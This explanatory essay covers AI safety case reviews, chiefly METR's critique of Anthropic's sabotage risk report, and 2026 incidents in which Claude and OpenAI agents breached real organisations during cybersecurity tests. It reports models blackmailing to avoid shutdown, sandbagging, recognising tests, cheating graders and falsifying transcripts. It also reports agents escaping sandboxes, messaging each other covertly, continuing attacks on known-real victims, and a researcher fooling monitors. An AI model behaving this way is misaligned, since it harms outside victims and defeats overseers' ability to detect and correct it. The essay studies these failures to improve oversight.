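One test supporting the second claim gave the model a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. Opus 4 couldn't avoid mentioning the side task in the reasoning text it writes to work through a problem before acting. For the third claim, the authors relied mainly on a pre-release audit of the model's behaviour. In extreme test scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed would shut it down, but it nearly always did so openly. The authors found no sign of a consistent hidden goal.

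Together, the claims imply that if a model attempts sabotage, makes mistakes and can't conceal them, someone will eventually notice, even if monitoring is patchy. Anthropic could then withdraw the model or monitor it more closely.

The authors applied this reasoning to nine "pathways" to catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models or running an unmonitored copy inside the company. They rated how often the model would have to misbehave in each and how difficult the hardest step would be. The three claims are most reassuring about sabotage that is difficult or has to happen often, and least reassuring about leaks of Anthropic's secrets, which could take a single easy action. The authors considered a leak the most likely pathway to a significant incident, though one far short of a catastrophe.

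Anthropic judged that the report also covered Claude Opus 4.1. The report did not cover Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, partly because these models were better at detecting when they were being tested. Anthropic had already released both when it finished the report, so the assessment was out of date for those two models when it was published.

### One question asked three times

After each claim, the authors asked whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. They identified several possible defeaters: Opus 4 might be sandbagging, behaving well only when it recognises a test, or leaving its real reasons out of its reasoning text. In each case, they judged serious distortion very unlikely. They also listed 13 assumptions behind their conclusion, with examples of what would cast doubt on each. One example was a use of the model that matched a pathway but was visible to fewer than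 25 technical staff.

*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how well this self-questioning worked. The review contains 12 criticisms, nine of them minor and three "significant", meaning that they create real uncertainty about a claim without threatening the main conclusion. Six of the 12, including two significant ones, are about the risk report's answers to the deception question.

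So the question was a good prompt for eliciting harms, because it made the authors write down doubts about their own evidence. But they also decided how much those doubts mattered, and METR thought they had dismissed some too easily. Barrett and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem by having other people attack a developer's argument.

### Two sets of reviewers

The internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, came from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. In an earlier talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader says that Anthropic's policy requires feedback from internal teams on its reports about models' abilities and safeguards. This feedback informs the final decisions of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The stress-testers serve as a second line of defence, looking for holes in the work of the staff who run the tests and build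 the safeguards.

For the pilot, the team had the same information as the authors. One of the authors says in another talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the team checked the facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote what was basically a critique. The team disagreed with some of the authors' framings but agreed with their conclusion.

METR's official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent it a draft that included text the company planned to redact. Soon afterwards METR received a draft of the internal review. It then spent about two months asking questions in writing and in calls. METR agreed that the risk was very low, accepted the report's conclusion on all nine pathways, and mostly agreed with the second and third claims.

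METR's agreement is therefore not a fully independent second opinion, because it had seen what the internal team thought. Some of its criticisms may also have started with that team. The table compares METR's main concerns with what the authors had written themselves:

| Concern | Authors | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motives may never appear in the reasoning text | Raised it, but expected other signs to give the model away | Significant issue: simple motives may need no written reasoning |
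| The model may recognise tests and behave well in them | Raised it, but thought the model too unreliable to keep this up | Significant issue: it may recognise tests without writing anything |
| Sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data may be easier than it looks | Rated the difficulty high for the first and moderate for the second | Significant issue: it is unclear what steps a model would need |
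| Audits may miss subtle misalignment | Raised it, but took some comfort from two trial audits | Minor issue: the trials used behaviour that was easy to find |
| The model may hide its abilities | Raised it, but thought this would serve few strategic ends | Minor issue: it might be waiting for a better opportunity |
| The model may steer safety research towards poor ideas | Mentioned it briefly | Minor issue: it deserves more attention |
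| Monitoring covers too little of staff's use | Raised it and proposed wider monitoring | Recommended testing monitors on known incidents |
| The model may leak company secrets | Called it the least well-mitigated pathway | No issue |

The authors and METR had mostly the same concerns. The authors had already discussed two of the three significant issues as weaknesses, but not the unexplained difficulty ratings. METR's main contribution was to argue that the known weaknesses were more serious than the authors allowed.

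Bowman and colleagues report that the internal team also raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. They largely agree with both reviews but don't endorse every concern. They think more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish without waiting for a consensus.

### The answer that turned out to be wrong

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or reject. METR's most valuable contribution came from one item on it, the assumption that training had not penalised Opus 4 for writing about scheming, deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning text.

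This matters because the authors expected a saboteur to reveal itself partly through what it wrote. If training punishes a model for revealing bad intentions, the model may keep them and learn not to reveal them. Reasoning text that shows no bad intentions would then be much weaker evidence that the model has none.

Anthropic first replied that the amount of such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged "internal miscommunications" that had become clear only because of METR's questions. It also said that it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models and that working with METR had sped up some of the changes.

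The mistake remained until an outsider asked about it, even though all the relevant information was inside the company and the internal team had the same access as the authors. METR found it by asking about an assumption that people at Anthropic apparently thought was already settled, then asking again when the first answer lacked detail. This didn't require a hostile stance. A company could copy this part of the process with little effort by having someone list the facts a safety argument depends on and ask the engineers who did the work to confirm each one.

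### What changed and what stayed in dispute

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic resolved some issues by changing its risk report and others by giving METR an explanation. Some of the final 12 were new, so it resolved more than 11. Only the final version is public, so readers can't see most of the criticisms that led to changes.

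Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the internal reviewers and METR led them to revise their threat models substantially. Their account doesn't separate the two teams' effects. After the August draft, they edited the report mainly to clarify the existing situation, and didn't add new safeguards.

The report lists ten projects that could reduce the risk or improve the assessment. One was to monitor most internal use of Claude automatically. According to the report, this might cut the risk by more than a factor of ten if the monitor could also interrupt the model. That is a large improvement from a fairly simple measure, which suggests that writing the report helped Anthropic see what it had left undone.

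The main remaining disagreement was about what a model can do without written reasoning. The risk report's second claim concerns complex tasks, but METR thought that recognising a test might be simple enough for Opus 4 to do almost instinctively. In that case, training could have taught the model to behave well in tests without producing any written reasoning for a monitor to catch.

Anthropic had anticipated this objection, arguing that Opus 4 would need to be extremely consistent to avoid a slip across hundreds of simulated situations. It also reported that the model clearly noticed it was in a test in about 5% of conversations with an automated auditor, and that its behaviour changed little when it did. But this figure counts only cases in which the model wrote that it had noticed, so it can't settle the dispute over whether the model recognised tests without writing so. METR still thought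 significant sabotage unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

They also disagreed about reward hacking, where a model earns a good score in training by cheating, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Anthropic penalised the cheating it caught, which could have taught Opus 4 to hide its cheating better. To check, the authors compared how often a classifier flagged cheating in the model's reasoning and code comments with how often it did so in full transcripts. A model that was learning to hide its cheating should have discussed it less while continuing to do it, but the two rates fell together.

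METR wasn't convinced. It argued that nobody knows how the two rates should change as a model learns concealment, so the same result could mean the model had become more honest or more careful about concealment.

METR also criticized the report's estimate that a model deliberately working badly would be unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. It pointed out that the direction of research matters as well as its speed, because a model that persuades a team to run the wrong experiment can do harm even if it writes excellent code for that experiment.

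### What METR had to take on trust

Few outside reviewers have had as much access as METR, but it could check only part of what it learned. Anthropic's report relied on Opus 4 being broadly similar to its predecessor, and supported this with an estimate of the increase in effective compute used to train it. METR saw the estimate and some of the method behind it but couldn't directly verify the numbers.

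To test the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence that none exist. The checklist answers remain confidential. METR also asked whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the report or the work behind it, and relied on Anthropic's statement that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage.

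Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could read METR's review before publication. METR says the company requested no changes and that the process was meant only to protect confidential information. METR also judged the redactions in the report reasonable. A company determined to mislead METR could probably still have done so, because much of the evidence came from the company.

Access also shaped what METR looked for. Because it had a detailed argument to review, it mostly tested that argument. It accepted that low risk across the nine pathways would mean low risk of sabotage overall, and it added no new pathway. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers saw far less but chose their own scope, and they raised accidents and staff relying too much on AI. METR learned things about training that those reviewers could not have known, but it did little to widen the range of harms covered. The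 two teams had different tasks, so the comparison can't show that access narrows a reviewer's view, but it does suggest asking reviewers for their own list of harms before they read the developer's.

### The reports of 2026

Anthropic has made these reports a regular practice. Four of them show how the company's rating and the outside scrutiny have developed:

| Report | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk | Outside review |
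|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Very low but not negligible | METR, on the whole report |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | METR, on two versions |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Very low | METR, on the section about automated research |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Low | None requested by the trust that can ask for one |

For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic again gave the redacted text to the Stress-Testing team and promised it to some outside reviewers. METR saw five redacted passages and a draft of the internal review. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026).

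Anthropic revised the report during this process, so METR published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February version because it assesses the report as METR first received it. This improves on the pilot because readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded. Appendices to the two reviews explain how they differ.

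METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again its main disagreement was about tests that the model might recognise. This time it also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which made it suspect there was more. It thought several supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

METR added that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence for a reviewer to use, but it isn't available before a launch. The review came too late to inform the decision to release the model, and an earlier review would have been less reassuring.

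Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered not only sabotage but also risks from automated research, where AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), published in May, did not criticize how Anthropic presented its evidence on this subject, but it raised the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so increase the danger, well before it automated research completely. It also advised Anthropic to improve its surveys of how staff use the models by changing the framing, asking more people and offering more detailed answer options. The wording of a survey, like the instructions given to red-teamers, can affect what a company learns. METR has separately tested Anthropic's internal monitoring.

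Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticises the same weakness in a post on Anthropic's report about a later model, Mythos Preview. It argues that the experiments give fairly weak evidence that the model is unable to evade monitoring, because the model may have recognised the tests and the testers may not have brought out its full abilities. Anthropic has meanwhile begun testing its audits more directly. It trained three versions of an internal model to commit sabotage, for example by deleting data, to see whether its audits would detect it. The sabotage was overt, so the experiment only partly answers METR's doubts about subtle sabotage.

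On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. These reports appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against biological weapons.

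Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the report in detail from outside the company. He says Anthropic's arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. This was a good use of doubt because it allowed for possible mistakes that the company couldn't pinpoint. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of one of his objections without changing its conclusion, which resembles METR's criticism of the pilot.

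Two details in his summary bear on the earlier review. One problem Anthropic disclosed was that it had exposed models' reasoning to pressure from grading, so the issue that METR's checklist brought to light in 2025 seems to have persisted. The list of pathways, which now has eight entries, also no longer includes leaks of company secrets, the pathway that was hardest to rule out in the pilot. There may be a good reason, since according to the pilot a leak would contribute little to a catastrophe, but the shorter list makes the remaining risks look better controlled.

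The August report includes a review by Claude, which shares at least one of Mowshowitz's concerns about the alignment tests. A model can read 186 pages without getting tired, and its objections are useful if they are correct. Its approval is much less useful, because the report is partly about whether Claude can be trusted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company plans to work with METR on an independent review of incidents during tests of its models in 2026, including one in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing.

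### Are the internal critics sincere?

Anthropic's policy calls for internal feedback, and the Stress-Testing team's assigned job is to look for flaws in the risk reports, whether or not its members are worried about a particular model. By the definitions used in research on dissent, its members are therefore closer to devil's advocates than to authentic dissenters.

But people probably have a reason for joining such a team. It also studies "model organisms", which are models it deliberately makes misaligned, much as biologists study disease in mice. In the *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* talk, the team's leader says that these examples could show whether a safety argument would catch a dangerous model and could provide the evidence needed to argue for a pause in development. Someone who does this work has probably thought hard about how Claude could go wrong and may sincerely expect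 it to.

The team might then resemble the advocate in Nemeth's experiment who was assigned to argue a position she believed. Her listeners still responded less creatively than those who faced an authentic dissenter. However, Nemeth's participants read short typed comments during a single discussion, while Anthropic's authors received long written critiques from colleagues who had seen the data. The authors also had weeks to respond and knew that the public would read the result. It is also hard to dismiss a factual error just because the reviewer was assigned to find errors.

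Internal reviewers have the advantage of being able to understand unpublished details without a series of calls. They can also object before a release, and the policy directs their feedback to the people who decide on releases. The Stress-Testing team had also written a separate report, which Anthropic shared with METR, on the evidence that Opus 4 fell below an important threshold for autonomous abilities.

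Their shared employer is a disadvantage for reasons beyond fear for their jobs. The authors counted damage to Anthropic as a route to catastrophe because they assumed the company reduces the overall risk from AI. They also thought Claude unlikely to leak secrets, partly because Anthropic is a "values-driven, debate-heavy organization" where it would see little wrongdoing to expose. Employees are likely to find both assumptions natural. But METR didn't list either as an issue, so an outside reviewer won't necessarily challenge them.

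Research methods can also create blind spots. The report treated two trial audits of deliberately misaligned models as some evidence that a real audit would catch a dangerous one. The Stress-Testing team specialises in this kind of research, so it is well qualified to judge such evidence but may also be inclined to value it. METR thought the report might have overstated the strength of this evidence.

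Readers can't tell from the published documents what the reviewers privately believed, or whether anyone on the team disagreed and was overruled. Both teams endorsed Anthropic's conclusion in 2025, but if the risk was very low, honest and timid critics would both have agreed. The arrangement will face a harder test when an internal reviewer thinks the risk is too high and the company wants to launch.

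Anthropic could learn more in the meantime by asking each reviewer for a private estimate of the risk before any discussion, much as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked people for their preferences before forming groups. The pilot report gives no number because the team that wrote it didn't think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. But two people could both accept "very low" when one means a chance of one in a thousand and the other means one in a million. Private estimates that far apart would reveal a disagreement that neither review could show.

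## Harms that developers' own checks missed in 2026

The reviews of Anthropic's pilot report dealt with sabotage that a model might attempt. By the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had actually broken into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can carry out such attacks. The harm came from safety work, since developers run these evaluations before a release to find out what safeguards a model needs.

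### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic described three breaches in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model's exercise was to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, ran the test environment. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The models treated the real companies they came across as part of the exercise.

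Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of the three breaches happened in April, but nobody at Anthropic noticed it until late July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic began searching its records two days later, reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found all three breaches by 24 July. The two victims it initially reached hadn't noticed anything either.

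The evidence had been in the records for up to about three months, and staff took two days to find it once a competitor's accident gave them a reason to look. RiskLens, the tool that matches new products with past incidents, relies on the same idea.

Anthropic lists several checks that could have helped. The most basic was to test every route to the internet before starting. Staff could also have monitored the logs live, read more of the transcripts, or told the model which systems were in scope. None of these checks requires imagining a new kind of harm. In 2025, METR uncovered a mistake about Anthropic's training by asking the company to confirm its assumptions one at a time. A similar list for these tests could have included the assumption that the machines were offline and named the person who had checked it by trying to connect.

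The models were an unreliable last check. In all four runs against the first company, Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. Only the internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the open connection, but a less fair one of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its victim was real.

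Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised continuous monitoring of transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside partners. It also temporarily halted some training and made organisational changes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary. After the first three breaches came to light, Anthropic disclosed a fourth on 9 September, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story in The Business Times.

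### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They worked in sandboxes (environments sealed off from other systems) and had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service. The design wrongly assumed that this service would not give them a way out and that agents in separate sandboxes would not communicate.

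In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives enough dates to reconstruct what its staff knew:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service during training | Around this time, an internal team noticed some of the agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert during ExploitGym | Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
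| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service after taking control of it | Found the takeover, rebuilt the service, fixed the known flaws and restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through the rebuilt service | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Did not detect it |
| 16–17 July | | Read Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
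| 19–20 July | Set off another alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore made the connection eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access through the service and nine days after the attack began. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had by then caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible.

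Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package service to leave one another messages, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about this message board or see why it mattered. This resembles the hidden profiles that Waddell and colleagues studied, in which members of a group each hold a different clue. One team at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access, another had seen agents cooperating, and a third was repairing a service that agents had taken over. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

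OpenAI also had a suitable check that it was not using widely enough. It monitored its models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used them for coding, and less in research. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after improving its ability to recognise exactly this behaviour.

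The test itself was also flawed. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had said that some might be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When persistent agents were given an impossible task, they looked for other ways to score. Some had learned to do this in training, where OpenAI's system rewarded cheating that it failed to catch. OpenAI found only in retrospect that this behaviour had increased during training.

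### What outsiders could investigate

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. A weekly meeting to discuss possible harms would be much too slow to catch this, whatever stance the participants took.

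OpenAI says its agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, so they searched for ways to fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Like Anthropic's models, the agents caused harm partly because they were wrong about their situation. A developer who considers only what a model can do could easily overlook this cause of harm.

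METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, so the two findings may concern different records. The accuracy of transcripts matters because both OpenAI and Anthropic now rely more on reading them.

The investigators did not examine why the earlier warnings failed to stop the test, and the public explanation of how staff handled those warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. They also did not cover the incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR admits it worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands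 by its conclusions, and OpenAI invited the team back twice to look at more data.

That explanation may also be incomplete. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication, according to The Business Times. The agents had also taken over a German website in the spring, and company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. In July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder.

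### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model responsible for most of the attack. It then paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

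The most relevant change is to how OpenAI handles alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the activity continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Staff are now expected to treat such an alert as real unless they can show otherwise, so a pause doesn't depend on the mood or courage of whoever is on call.

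In September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's new internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. This time the company responded by pausing training of its most capable models, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### Risks that were already on the list

OpenAI had named a risk close to this one more than a year earlier. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it closely tracks a dangerous ability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Risks that don't yet meet these criteria go into research categories, which in April 2025 included long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards.

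The research categories let staff record a half-formed concern, but the criteria only sort risks that someone has already suggested. Slow harms are also less likely to meet these criteria. Growing dependence on AI, for example, is neither instantaneous nor easy to measure. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework.

The framework also ties many of its safeguards to release. Models with "High" capability need them before deployment, and only models that reach the "Critical" level also need them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models in public use and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check just before release would not have covered it. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its safety rules were out of date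 and began to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

METR tried to assess the danger from internal models before the incidents came to light. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

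It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to stop, and that this would probably change within months. A summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. Examples of overstepping include breaking out of sandboxes and using software flaws to reach the internet.

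An outside organisation had described this kind of behaviour in a report that both companies contributed to. The July attack also broadly fits METR's conclusion. The agents went undetected for days while OpenAI wasn't actively looking for them, but OpenAI traced them within about a day of investigating the alert on 19 July. They weren't strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them itself.

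METR's process also had weaknesses. A company could withdraw without a public announcement and could redact private information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Readers can rely on the report for the harms METR described, but it may not include everything the companies knew.

### A researcher in the role of a rogue Claude

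At least one role-play inside a frontier AI developer has a published result. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic under instructions to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught, according to *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise.

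With access to internal systems and only modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But METR points out that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could also have read his notes and brainstorming. A model does much of its planning in text that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

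This correction is as useful as the result. A person playing Claude can think in private, and an engineer playing a family doctor may have more spare time than the doctor. Anyone who runs a role-play should therefore ask afterwards how the player differs from the character and which findings depend on that difference.

The exercise avoids one problem with assigned critics, which is that colleagues may discount an objection from someone who was told to object. When the role-player switches off a monitor, he demonstrates a weakness regardless of what he believes. It is less clear how much the role contributed, because there was no comparison with an experienced security tester who had the same access and might have found the same weaknesses without playing a role. The role-player was also looking for ways past known safeguards, a narrower task than listing overlooked harms.

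The July incidents also don't show whether such an exercise would have prevented them. The researcher tested the monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents, while the breaches took place through a partner's test environment. In its account of the breaches, Anthropic doesn't mention any premortem or role-play beforehand, and OpenAI refers in general terms to its existing red-teaming. Without a record of which harms staff had imagined before the tests, nobody can tell which others they would have thought of if they had taken a different stance.

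A premortem that began with "our test has hurt another company" might well have led someone to ask whether the machines were offline. But staff at OpenAI had already seen agents getting around restrictions. Klein claims that premortems make people more alert to early signs of trouble. OpenAI would have needed that alertness on 27 June, but the incident doesn't test his claim.

### Safety cases for training

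In late September, while training of its most capable models was paused, OpenAI described how a developer could make a safety case for training a new model. Mowshowitz doubts that the proposal is sufficient, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

Google DeepMind wrote its safety case about a model it had already trained. A safety case for training has to cover a model that is still changing, and evidence from an early stage may not hold later, as the rise in cheating during OpenAI's training runs shows. A developer would have to revise the case as training proceeds and stop training if new evidence no longer supports the case.

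A safety case for ExploitGym would have needed the claim that agents couldn't reach the internet, and the events of early July show how difficult that claim could be to defend. The takeover that staff discovered on 5 July was strong evidence against it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its tests on 7 July, but agents were online again by the early hours of 8 July and later exploited another flaw. To defend the claim, OpenAI would have needed evidence that no such flaw remained, or that a second barrier would hold if one did. Writing a safety case might have revealed that this evidence was missing, but only if someone had asked whether the list of flaws was complete.

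By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

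These three goals closely match what went wrong in July. They are sensible to test, but the experiment by Feffer and colleagues suggests that the harm named in an attacker's instructions affects how often attacks succeed. OpenAI could vary the goals, or have some attacking models look for harms that nobody has listed.

OpenAI has since proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. For the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

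It also depends on agreeing on how capable a model is. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.
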